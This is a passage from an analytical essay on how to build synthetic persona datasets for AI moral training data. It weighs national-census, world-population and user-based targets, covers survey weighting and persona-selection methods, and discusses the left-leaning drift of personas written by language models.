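If an American persona goes to church, the language model generated that detail. The Indian set includes religion, but apparently only in the extended version, since the documentation lists it among the fields that the open version leaves out. PERSONA gives its Americans a religion, an ideology and political views, but these can't come from the census files. One of its published examples is a ten-year-old girl whose religion is "Protestant" and whose ideology is "Believes in fairness and kindness".

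In the Nemotron sets, some of a persona's values come from randomly drawn personality scores. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Personas who score below 35 on openness, between 6% and 7% of the total, get a description that includes the words "Traditional in thinking". By NVIDIA's account, the average and spread are the same for everyone, so an 80-year-old is no more likely to get this description than a 20-year-old. The share of explicitly traditional thinkers therefore depends on the cutoff chosen for the openness score, not on how traditional the country is.

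The language model fills in whatever the personality draw doesn't settle, either when it writes the persona or later when it answers as that persona. The census facts may not constrain the model much. When Castricato and colleagues had models first summarize the parts of a persona relevant to a question, the models dropped age and lifestyle most often. The researchers also removed attributes one at a time and found that no single attribute dominated the persona's choices.

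Pollsters have the same problem with real people. Song and Hong cite a simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic error. Weighting corrects the size of each group but does not change the mix of views within it.

### How model-written detail shifts opinion

Developers often add detail to bare census facts in the hope of making personas more realistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested what this does to their opinions. The researchers drew 1,000 people per US state from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state. They then made four versions of these people, each with more model-written content than the last:

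- the census facts alone
- the same facts plus income, education, occupation and similar details, which a model picked mostly from fixed categories
- all of that plus subjective traits that a model wrote freely, such as political affiliation and leisure interests
- a free-form description that a model wrote from the census facts

Six open models wrote personas, and the researchers had models vote as one another's personas in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Every version of the personas started from the same kind of census draw, so the demographic mix can't explain differences between them.

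Personas built only from census facts came closest to the real election results. As the amount of model-written text in the personas grew, the simulated voters moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the free-form personas gave every state to the Democrats in 2024, when Donald Trump won 31 of the 50. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. Several prompts urging neutrality made no substantial difference. One model, the chat version of Yi-34B, leaned clearly to the right instead, so the direction depends on the model.

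The drift also appeared in questions about everyday choices. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so they couldn't tell which personas were more accurate. They did have human answers to 500 questions from Pew surveys, and there too, model-written detail made the match worse.

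The texts suggest a reason. The more the models wrote, the more positive and subjective the descriptions became. Words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was mostly absent. A population with so few bitter, poor or lonely people would probably vote differently from the real one.

These were mostly models from 2023 and 2024 answering multiple-choice questions, so the amount of drift may differ in newer models or longer moral judgments. But the direction matches Bernardelle and colleagues' finding that most Persona Hub personas gave left-libertarian answers. NVIDIA's portraits may drift the same way. They most resemble the free-form version, since a language model writes them from demographic facts and a personality profile.

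Personas should contain more than census facts, and the extra detail should come from real people. A profile with only census facts leaves the answering model to supply the views, and Russo and colleagues found that such profiles didn't improve the match with human moral judgments. A developer can draw religion, party and answers to moral questions from a survey, as Agarwal and colleagues did for PLURAL, and leave a model to write only less important details, such as hobbies.

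### The case for the nation

Even a perfect match would leave open why a model should reflect one country's moral outlooks. NVIDIA's answer is "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should be able to build AI from its own data and for its own purposes. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) invites developers to "Build AI that understands American culture and values". *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) is meant to support AI systems that reflect Japanese society, and *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* is intended to reduce reliance on Western-centric datasets. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to encourage national AI projects, because it sells the chips they need.

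A serious argument for matching a national census starts from self-government. People who live under the same laws have to settle some moral questions together, such as whether a doctor may help a patient die, and they have a right to do so through their own debates and votes. If millions of them consult a model while they make up their minds, the model affects their debates. If its outlook comes from elsewhere, outsiders gain influence that nobody in the country agreed to. On this view, a model for Japan should reflect the mix of outlooks found in Japan.

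The argument for matching a national census is stronger when a language is spoken mainly in one country. Most people who write to a chatbot in Japanese live in Japan, so a model can use the language to infer roughly which public to represent. This doesn't work for English, Spanish or French, which are spoken in many countries.

A national target also has the practical advantage that outsiders can check it. Bae, Song and Hong could measure how far the Korean personas were from the population because public agencies publish detailed tables. A company's claim to match its own users is much harder to verify.

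The last step of the argument is the weakest, because keeping foreign influence out of a national debate doesn't require a model to copy the country's distribution of views. A model that set out the main positions without choosing between them might keep it out equally well. The argument also applies only to questions that a country decides by law, so it gives no obvious reason why advice about forgiving a friend or caring for an aging parent should follow national proportions.

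### Non-citizens, minorities and foreign users

Anyone matching personas to a national census has to decide who belongs to the nation. The 2024 Korean census counted 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 and over, or 4.3% of adults. Of the populations Song and Hong compared with the Korean personas, Korean nationals alone were the closest match. This is only circumstantial evidence that NVIDIA left foreigners out, because the comparison covers just age, sex and province. If NVIDIA did leave them out, no persona in the set has the perspective of a migrant worker in Korea.

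This exclusion is hard to defend on grounds of self-government, because foreign residents live under Korean law too. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought that justice depends on a political community's shared understandings, and he also argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a country must offer the guest workers it admits a path to citizenship. The resident register that Korean pollsters use includes Koreans who live abroad and omits foreigners who live in Korea, whereas the US census counts residents regardless of citizenship. PERSONA keeps citizenship as an attribute, so its users can at least see whom they are including.

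Small minorities within a country are harder to represent, because even an accurate census match gives them very few personas. Jains made up about 0.4% of India's population in the 2011 census, so a matching set of 1,000 personas would include about four Jains. Four personas can't show much of the disagreement among Jains, and if the model writes one badly, a quarter of the Jain personas are wrong.

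The self-government argument may not favor matching the national population. Sikhs are under 2% of India's people but a majority in the state of Punjab, which has its own legislature. If sharing a legislature makes people a moral community, Punjab is arguably one too. A developer could match each state separately, but would then need a reason to stop at states rather than districts or congregations.

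The objection that matters most in practice is that people use models outside the country whose census was matched. The simulated tool users in *Nemotron 3 Super* come from the US set, and the developers also translated English training examples into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. If those examples included American personas, a user in Germany gets a model that learned what people want partly from American personas whose words were translated into German. NVIDIA (2026) lists the deployment area of a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as global. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their American personas don't represent the world, and suspect that GPT-4 simulates them well because Americans are already overrepresented in its training data.

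One solution is to train a separate model for each country, as NVIDIA did for Japan. This only helps countries that have a persona set and a developer willing to train on it, and NVIDIA's collection covers ten countries. Everyone else will use a model built for another population, and no single country's census is the right target for such a model.

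## Matching the world's population

A chatbot that people use everywhere has no single national public, so a developer may want its personas to reflect humanity as a whole. No agency takes a census of the world, so the developer has to combine two kinds of source. Population tables show how many people of each age and sex live in each country, and cross-national surveys show what those people think. The formula for the share of a view then needs one more factor, each country's share of humanity:

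share of the view = sum over all countries and groups of (country's share of humanity × group's share of the country × fraction of the group that holds the view)

The first two factors usually come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the population tables published by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). According to IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, the tables cover 237 countries and areas and use data from 1,910 censuses. The figures are still estimates, and even the one for India, the world's most populous country, is a projection because India has not completed a census since 2011.

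### Three meanings of "the world"

A world target can give equal shares to people, countries or cultural regions. India and Estonia illustrate the difference between the first two. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives the UN's world total as 8.25 billion in October 2025, growing by 69 million a year, which implies about 8.30 billion in mid-2026. Andhrajyothy's *దేశంలోని మొత్తం జనాభా 147.66 కోట్లు* (2026) reported in November that the UN Population Fund puts India's population at 1.4766 billion. That is 17.8% of the world total. StatisticsTimes' *Population of Estonia* (2026) gives the UN's projection for Estonia as 1,331,062 in July 2026.

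| | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's people | 17.8% | 0.016% |
| Expected count in 10,000 personas, one share per person | 1,779 | 1.6 |
| Expected count in 10,000 personas, one share per country | 42 | 42 |

If a developer gives every country the same number of personas, each Estonian counts for as much as 1,100 Indians. Allocating personas by population instead leaves Estonia with very few, and a random draw of 10,000 has a one in five chance of including no Estonians.

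The figure of 42 personas per country also depends on which list of countries the developer uses. The UN's list of 237 includes Vatican City, whose 500 or so residents would get as many personas as India. If the developer used only the UN's 193 member states, each country would get 52.

Cultural regions are harder to define. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel grouped countries into zones by their answers to values surveys, and recent versions of their map have eight. An even split would give each zone 1,250 of the 10,000 personas. But four of the zones are Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe and the English-speaking countries. Together these have about a seventh of the world's people, and they would get half the personas. Merging the three European zones into one would reduce that share to a third.

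### Adding views from surveys

The best-known source for the third factor is the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. National teams usually draw a random sample of households and interview one adult in each. The survey requires at least 1,200 interviews in most countries and 1,000 in very small ones, so sample sizes have little to do with population. About 1,700 Indians and 4,000 Canadians took part in the seventh round, which began in 2017, so a developer who simply pooled the answers would give Canada more than twice as much weight as India.

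The published data include weights to correct this. One weight adjusts each national sample for groups that are too small or too large in it. Another scales every country to the same number of respondents, which gives one share per country, and a third scales each country to its population. For a target with one share per person, the calculation is roughly

weight of a respondent = number of adults in the country ÷ number of respondents there

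By this formula, each Indian respondent stands for about 600,000 adults and each Canadian for about 8,000. An error in the Indian sample therefore shifts the world total far more than the same error in the Canadian one.

Hu and colleagues count 97,221 respondents in 66 countries and territories in the seventh round of the World Values Survey. Roughly four fifths of the world's people live in those places. Only four of them are in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), with about a third of that region's population. Estonia is also missing, although a sister project, the European Values Study, covers it. If a developer drops the missing countries and rescales the rest, India's share rises from 17.8% to about 22%. The developer could instead borrow answers from neighboring countries, but that assumes, for example, that Tanzanians think like Kenyans.

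Even in the countries it covers, the survey misses people who don't live in private households, such as prisoners, homeless people and soldiers in barracks. Some national teams also leave out politically or religiously sensitive questions, which are often the moral questions a developer most needs.

The survey generally covers only people aged 18 and over. This excludes almost 30% of humanity and changes the balance between countries. Nigeria has about twice as many people as Japan, but half of Nigerians are under 18, so it has only about 1.2 times as many adults. A developer who takes country totals from the UN and views from the survey would give Nigeria its full share of personas but base them all on adults' views. Surveys of younger people exist but cover other topics. For example, Hu and colleagues use a survey of 20,103 American high-school students that is about health and safety.

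It may be reasonable to leave children out of a set of personas that judge moral dilemmas, as most countries leave them out of elections. The developer should then also base each country's share on its adult population, and describe the target as the world's adults.

### Persona 8B

The most literal attempt to simulate the world is Persona 8B, a collection that Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, built for testing software and chatbots on simulated users. It has about 8.3 billion records, roughly one for each person alive. The team chose that number. They generated ten billion records, removed about 253 million duplicates and a few contradictory records, and then discarded another 1.35 billion to reach the size they wanted. (Their detailed accounting ends at 8.4 billion.)

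Each record can hold 1,290 attributes, 113 of them about values and beliefs, such as religiosity and political leaning. To keep the attributes consistent, the software draws them in order from a dependency graph, which works like the chain of tables behind NVIDIA's personas. The graph has 6,999 links, and the researchers linked two attributes only where a dataset reports one broken down by the other.

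Many attributes depend on several others, and often no table covers the whole combination. The software then combines separate tables:

chance of a value ∝ its share of the whole population × an adjustment for each known attribute × 1 if the rules allow it, 0 if they don't

In symbols, p(v) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v), where each adjustment within r(v) is the value's share among people with the known attribute, divided by its share among everyone. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

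Li and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for English proficiency. In their example, 15% of all people are native speakers, compared with 60% of those whose main language is English and 35% of those in North America. For a persona with both attributes, the score for "native" is 0.15 × (60/15) × (35/15), or 1.4. Scoring the other levels the same way and rescaling gives "native" a 75% chance. A rule sets the chance of "none" to zero, because someone whose main language is English must know some English.

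Multiplying the adjustments treats each attribute as separate evidence. If two attributes largely overlap, as region and religion do in much of the world, the method can count the same influence twice. A persona from a religious region who also belongs to its main religion could end up more traditional than such people are.

The full collection is not public. Li and colleagues released 999,847 records, most of which they derived from real people.

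| Source | Records | Share | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | 32.3% | People notable enough for an article |
| Stack Overflow survey | 113,120 | 11.3% | Software developers |
| Amazon reviews | 97,915 | 9.8% | Frequent reviewers |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 | 6.4% | Americans |
| PRISM | 1,487 | 0.1% | Participants in a study of chatbot preferences |
| Volunteers | 355 | <0.1% | People who answered a public appeal |
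| Dependency graph | 400,000 | 40.0% | Invented people |

The 599,847 records from real people are clearly unrepresentative, so the team chose the 400,000 invented ones to compensate. They calibrated the combined set on four margins: age, region, gender identity, and urban or rural residence. For each category, they calculated how many invented records it needed:

records needed = target share × (real records with a known value + 400,000) − real records already in the category

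If a region should have 25% of a million records and the real people supply 20,000, the invented ones must supply the other 230,000. This correction fails when a group is already too large, because the formula then gives a negative number. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a million records should include roughly 42,000 of them. The General Social Survey alone contributes 63,532, and adding invented records can't reduce that number. Li and colleagues list the targets they couldn't meet in an audit file and call the match "best-effort".

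Dropping the real people would not help, because the 400,000 invented records were designed to include too few people from the groups that Wikipedia and the surveys overrepresent.

Neither version represents the world well enough for moral training data. The full collection is the better candidate because it starts from population statistics, but none of the team's validation studies compares its personas' beliefs with a real population's. The released set approximates four margins but, like a raked pool, can still get their combinations wrong. It also contains little information about many people's views. For instance, the General Social Survey records use 18 survey variables and leave everything else blank.

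Li and colleagues say that a group of their personas is not a probability sample of a real population. Their 355 volunteers have a regional mix that looks fairly global (20% South Asian, 19% sub-Saharan African and 6% North American), but the team chose not to weight them because nobody knows who saw the appeal for volunteers but didn't respond.

Their experiments also show that results can depend heavily on which model plays the personas. With identical personas, the share who chose a paid plan on one product page ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across three models. If moral judgments varied that much between models, even a perfectly representative set of personas would be of little use.

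### Matching answers instead of demographics

Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by matching personas on their answers to a 50-statement personality questionnaire, which about a million people had taken, instead of on their demographics. If the model makes everyone too agreeable, the method can compensate by choosing more disagreeable personas. The chosen personas may then no longer match any census.

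The selection has two stages. In the first, the researchers estimate how common each pattern of answers is among humans and among personas. Every persona gets a density ratio, which is a form of importance weight:

weight of a persona = how common its answers are among humans ÷ how common they are among personas

or wᵢ = r_human(xᵢ) / r_persona(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the list of answers from persona i. The 70% of personas with the highest weights go through to the second stage.

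The second stage uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each persona can be thought of as a small pile of sand and each human respondent as a hole of fixed size. The cost of moving sand from persona i to human j grows with the difference between their answers:

Cᵢⱼ = sum over questions k of ωₖ (xᵢₖ − yⱼₖ)²

Here yⱼₖ is the human's answer to question k, and ωₖ is the importance of that question. The algorithm looks for a plan Γ, where Γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from i to j, that empties every pile, fills every hole and minimizes

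sum over all pairs of Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε × sum over all pairs of Γᵢⱼ (log Γᵢⱼ − 1)

The second term spreads the sand over more holes, which makes the plan easier to compute. A persona's chance of selection is then proportional to exp(−c̄ᵢ/τ), where c̄ᵢ is its average moving cost and τ controls how heavily the method penalizes distance.

A small example with one question and three possible answers shows both stages. It ignores the spreading term and sets τ to 0.3.

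| Answer | Humans | Persona pool | Density ratio | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 29% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 57% | 48% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% | 30% |

The first stage removes 30 of every 100 personas, all of them with answer 1. It can't add personas with answer 3, so that answer is still too rare. In the second stage, some of the probability mass at answers 1 and 2 has to move to where it is still too low, while the mass at answer 3 stays where it is. Personas with answer 3 therefore need the least movement and have the best chance of selection. The final match is close, but it depends on τ. Answer 3 would end up with 18% of the personas if τ were 1, and 74% if it were 0.1. The formula doesn't guarantee the human proportions, so the developer has to check the result.

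Hu and colleagues compared their aligned set with six public ones. The table shows the average of four measures of distance from human answers, so lower is better. The first column covers the personality test they used for matching, averaged over three models. The second covers three other questionnaires, on grit, concern for the future and traits associated with firstborn children.

| Persona set | Personality test | Other questionnaires |
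|---|---|---|
| Aligned set | 0.186 | 0.226 |
| Same pool before alignment | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| Bavard | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Google Synthetic | 0.384 | 0.353 |
| AlignX | 0.401 | 0.480 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.417 | 0.441 |
| Persona Hub | 0.453 | 0.348 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.474 | 0.349 |

The aligned set is the best in both columns, but most of its lead over the public sets comes from the pool, which Hu and colleagues derived from real people's online posts. Alignment reduced the distance by a further 29% on the personality test, but by only 5% on the other questionnaires.

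For moral data, the World Values Survey is a more relevant test. For this test, Hu and colleagues retrieved suitable personas from the aligned set and had a model rewrite them for particular places. The rewritten personas were only 4% to 8% closer to real respondents than the best public set in each of three regions, on the measure that compares answers one question at a time. The instructions may partly explain the small gain. For the United States, they specified a persona with "mainstream perspectives on national identity, civic engagement, and social justice", which is a poor way to find people who disagree with the mainstream.

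The million human respondents chose to take a personality test online, in English, so they are not a random sample of humanity either. Villagers without internet access are missing. The test also measures traits such as talkativeness, and two equally talkative people can disagree completely about euthanasia. The method would work with any questionnaire, so a developer could replace the personality test with moral questions from the World Values Survey and weight the respondents by population, which Hu and colleagues did not try.

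### Personas from survey respondents

Copying values from survey respondents is a more direct way to make personas' values realistic. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead took age, gender, occupation and location from tables and had a model infer each persona's core values from them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between the personas' answers and real World Values Survey answers was 31.7% smaller than with earlier methods, but the values are still the model's guesses.

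Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, instead built each persona from an individual World Values Survey respondent. They turned each of the person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into a short description. A model then read these descriptions and answered other questions from the survey. The researchers averaged the model's answers over many personas to get a prediction for the country.

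They tested this with 12 models, for the United Kingdom and nine places chosen for their very different values, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden. The value personas usually predicted a country's average answers better than personas with only demographic traits or a request to answer as a typical resident. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually simulate badly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, which suggests that the descriptions already contained most of what the model needed.

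The answers still varied less than people's do. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely, but this also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues add a correction:

new share of answer k ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for the answer, rₖ is its position on the scale and T is the temperature. They choose β so that the average stays where it was. For example, suppose a model playing one persona gives these probabilities on a five-point scale:

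| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% | 10% | 3.96 |
| Temperature 2 | 5.8% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 52.1% | 18.4% | 3.69 |
| With correction | 2.6% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 54.7% | 25.7% | 3.96 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the others. The corrected answers varied about as much as real ones. But the correction adds variety by making each persona less predictable, so some of that variety is random and doesn't reflect differences between people's values. The randomness is harmless when only national totals matter, but in training data it could produce a devout persona who approves of something her faith forbids, with nothing in her description to explain why.

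These results cover ten places, each taken separately. To build a world set, a developer would draw respondents from every surveyed country and apply the population weights. The test questions also came from the same survey as the descriptions. Abels and colleagues caution that better national averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. Even so, this method has the best claim of those tried so far to represent the world's moral outlooks, because the values come from people whom survey teams selected and interviewed.

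### Equal persons or equal peoples

Better data can't settle whether a world target should give equal shares to persons or to peoples. The case for persons is that everyone has the same moral standing wherever they live. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), holds that individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, and that families, nations and states matter only indirectly. On this view, nothing could justify giving Estonia and India equal shares, which would count one Estonian as much as 1,100 Indians.

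Giving each country an equal share also makes the result depend on political history. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, one country became 15. Under this rule, the same people would have gone from one share to 15, even if their values had not changed.

The case for representing peoples starts from the fact that people learn their moral outlooks from communities with their own languages, religions and histories. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), imagined peoples, not individuals, agreeing as equals on the principles of international relations. If each people's tradition deserves to be heard, one or two Estonians in a set with 1,779 Indians are not enough, because a model trained on that set might learn almost nothing about how Estonians reason.

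Rawls's argument is hard to apply to persona data. He was asking how societies should treat each other, not whose views should shape advice to an individual. He also gave equal standing only to peoples whose institutions meet certain standards of decency, so a developer who followed him would have to decide which countries meet them.

Allocating personas by country also represents peoples poorly. India's 42 personas would have to cover Tamils, Bengalis, Punjabis and many others, and the Kurds, who number at least 30 million, would get no share of their own because they have no state.

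The equal-persons rule is therefore better when personas' answers work like votes, for example when the model learns to give the answer that most personas prefer or to give answers in proportion to their support. The equal-countries rule makes more sense for collecting data. A survey needs about as many interviews to describe Estonia as to describe India, which is a good reason for the World Values Survey's similar sample sizes and for PLURAL's 100 respondents per country. A developer can collect equal samples and then weight them by population, with a minimum share for small groups if one or two personas are too few.

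However, weighting by population would make more than a third of the personas Indian or Chinese, and models tend to simulate non-Western publics less accurately than Western ones. Abels and colleagues found that even a model asked to answer as a "typical human" gave answers that fell in the Catholic European zone of the map. Unless the personas are given real people's values, a set with the right number of Indians could still contain mostly European opinions.

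## Matching the developer's users

Most people in a world set have never used the product. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number at more than 1 billion in August 2026, still only about one adult in six. A developer may prefer to represent only its own users, since they are the ones who ask the model for advice and act on it.

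To work out how common a view should be in the set, the developer needs each group's share of its users and the fraction of users in each group who hold the view. The developer knows more about the shares than anyone outside the company does, but the fractions are much harder to get.

### Estimating who the users are

A developer can start with its own account records. OpenAI uses self-reported ages and excludes users who report no age or an age under 18, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. OpenAI doesn't ask for gender, so it compares first names with outside lists and accepts only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. Quartz notes that the 2025 study dropped all ambiguous or unlisted names.

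Dropping the names that the lists can't classify can hide a large error in the estimated share of women. Suppose the lists can classify 60% of a country's users, and 52% of those have feminine names. Women could then be anywhere from 31% of all users, if the other 40% are all men, to 71%, if they are all women. A name list made for one country can also misclassify users in another. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

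Location comes from the country attached to each request. This is fairly reliable for most people but wrong for those who route their traffic through another country. It also doesn't show where people learned their values. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so a user in Dubai is more likely to be Indian than Emirati. The language of the messages helps, but it can't distinguish a Mexican from a Spaniard.

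A developer can survey its users about anything, but only some will answer. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a survey of a random sample of people who use Claude, the company's assistant. Anthropic linked the answers to usage records and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks, which left about 9,700 people. Only 12% were women. That imbalance may partly reflect Claude's users and partly reflect who answers surveys or uses Claude often, so a developer shouldn't copy the 12% into a persona set.

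The same survey is a good test of how well a model can guess who people are from what they type. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, apparently because managers mostly ask Claude for help with other things. A developer who inferred jobs from tasks would miss most of the managers. People also ask on behalf of others, as when a mother asks about her son's homework. The day of the week matters too, since about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat and office-work products are personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends.

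Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish or on indirect measures. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, for example, uses web traffic, which misses people who only use a phone app. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a few labs hold most of the data on real use, and that public collections of conversations overrepresent casual use.

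### Who uses ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's latest figures for ChatGPT cover September 2026 and come from a sample of 1 million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compared them with the earliest month in the data.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From users with feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
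| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The gender gap has closed, at least among people whose names OpenAI can classify. The age gap is still large. People aged 18 to 24 make up about one in seven of the world's adults but send nearly a third of the messages. People over 65 make up about the same share of adults but send one message in 37.

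Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages. Comparing that figure with the more recent 30.6% makes the fall look steeper than it was, because the older report used an age bracket one year wider and a different sample.

World averages also hide large differences between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where women's names most outnumber men's, and Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali as those where men's names most outnumber women's. A developer who applied the worldwide 52% share of women's names to every country would make women far more common among Pakistani personas than among Pakistani users. Over half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

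Anthropic's country figures are more useful here than OpenAI's, which rank countries by messages per person and don't show each country's share of use. In September 2025 Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The inverse of that ratio is the importance weight that would turn a sample of Claude use into a sample of the world's working-age people.

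| Country | Claude use relative to population | Weight needed for a world target |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| India | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 5 |

Without weights, each Singaporean counts for as much as 23 Nigerians. Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per person went with 0.7% more use per person, so a country with ten times the GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much per person. Use per person was still uneven in Anthropic's January 2026 report, although India's large population put it among the top five countries in total use.

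These differences between countries don't show how rich the users are within each one, though their occupations give a hint. Roughly 30% of Anthropic's survey respondents work in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and few are drivers, cooks or builders.

### No data on moral outlook

OpenAI's tables break messages down by month, country, age, type of name, subscription plan, topic, relation to work and kind of request, but not by religion, politics or moral views. A developer could try to infer these views from conversations, but most people who ask for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula give no sign of them, and those who do bring them up may not be typical.

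A developer can estimate its users' views by taking each group's views from a general survey, such as the World Values Survey, and reweighting the groups to match its users. This assumes, for example, that young Nigerians who use ChatGPT think like those who don't. Suppose half of a group holds a view, and 15% of those who hold it use the product, compared with 5% of those who don't. The survey estimate for the group would be 50%, but 75% of the group's users would hold the view.

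Whether users are excluded can also be related to their values. OpenAI's sample leaves out users who opted not to let the company train on their data. These users presumably care more about privacy than others do, so personas built from the sample's statistics would understate that concern.

A developer could fix much of this by surveying its users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* collected interviews from Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI. Users responded to an open invitation, and the interviews were not a moral questionnaire, but they show that very large numbers of users will answer personal questions. If a developer put standard World Values Survey questions to a random sample of its users, it could compare their answers directly with those of non-users in the same country. Until someone does this, developers can match a "user-matched"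 persona set to their users on age and country, but can only guess at those users' moral views.

### Accounts, messages, tokens and revenue

"Our users" can also mean different populations, depending on what the developer counts. Suppose a product has 1,000 users with one account each. The 200 heavy users each send 30 messages a week and the 800 light users each send five, so 20% of users send 60% of the messages. Heavy users' messages are also twice as long, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Half of the heavy users and one in 40 light users pay for a subscription. Among heavy users, 70% hold a particular moral view, compared with 40% of light users.

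| Unit counted | Heavy users' share | Light users' share | Holders of the view in 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20% | 80% | 460 |
| Messages | 60% | 40% | 580 |
| Tokens | 75% | 25% | 625 |
| Revenue | 83% | 17% | 650 |

The view is in the minority if the developer counts people and in the majority by any other measure, even though people's opinions are the same in both cases.

Real data have the same problem. OpenAI's age figures count messages, while Al Bayan's *الشباب الأكثر استخداماً لـ«شات جي بي تي»* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that 53% of ChatGPT's *users* are aged 18 to 34, so neither figure can be used to check the other. Counting tokens would favor well-paid work. Anthropic found that a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third.

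To count people instead of messages, the developer divides each message's weight by the number of messages its sender wrote. In the example, the heavy users' 6,000 messages then count as 200 people and the light users' 4,000 as 800. This is easy for the developer, but an outsider with only the published shares can't do it because the shares don't include the number of messages per person in each group.

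For moral training data, counting people is the most defensible of these options, because using a model heavily for work such as coding shouldn't give someone more say on assisted dying. A developer could instead count only conversations that ask for personal advice, which would fit the purpose better but would bring back some of the tilt toward rich countries. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework is most common in the poorest countries and personal use in the richest, so rich countries' share of personal conversations is probably even higher than their share of all use.

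### How a model can select its users

A target based on current users also depends on who has already left. Suppose two groups with different moral outlooks start with 500 users each. The model's answers suit group A a little better, so 90% of A's members stay from one period to the next, compared with 80% of B's. Nobody new joins. After n periods,

A's share = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ)

After five periods, 295 members of A and 164 of B remain, so the shares are about 64% and 36%. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any product.

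So far this is ordinary attrition, but it becomes a feedback loop when the developer retrains. If the developer matches its personas to the remaining users, 64% of the new data will reflect A's outlook. Suppose the new model suits A better still, so that 92% of A and 76% of B now stay each period. After five more periods, A makes up 82% of the users, compared with 76% at the original rates, so retraining accounts for 6 points. A developer who looks only at satisfaction among current users would see it rise throughout.

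New users slow this down. If equal numbers of each group join every period and the original rates hold, the user base settles at two thirds A and one third B, because A's members stay twice as long on average. Counting messages instead of people would probably speed this up. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so those who stay would count for more over time.

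Some research has examined this mechanism outside chatbots. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically that training for the best average performance can shrink a minority group when people leave systems that serve them badly. In its user study of a text-completion tool, a training method that protects the worst-served group improved minority users' satisfaction. This is evidence for one step of the mechanism, but the study didn't observe a user base narrowing over time, and it concerned ways of writing, not moral outlooks.

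Published figures show that ChatGPT's users have become older, more female and less English-speaking since 2024, which doesn't look like a narrowing user base. But a fast-growing product can steadily lose one kind of person and still look more diverse each year because so many new people join, and its users can become more varied in age while their moral views converge. To detect the loop, a developer would have to survey users' moral views and compare how many people with each outlook stayed before and after retraining.

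### The argument from being affected

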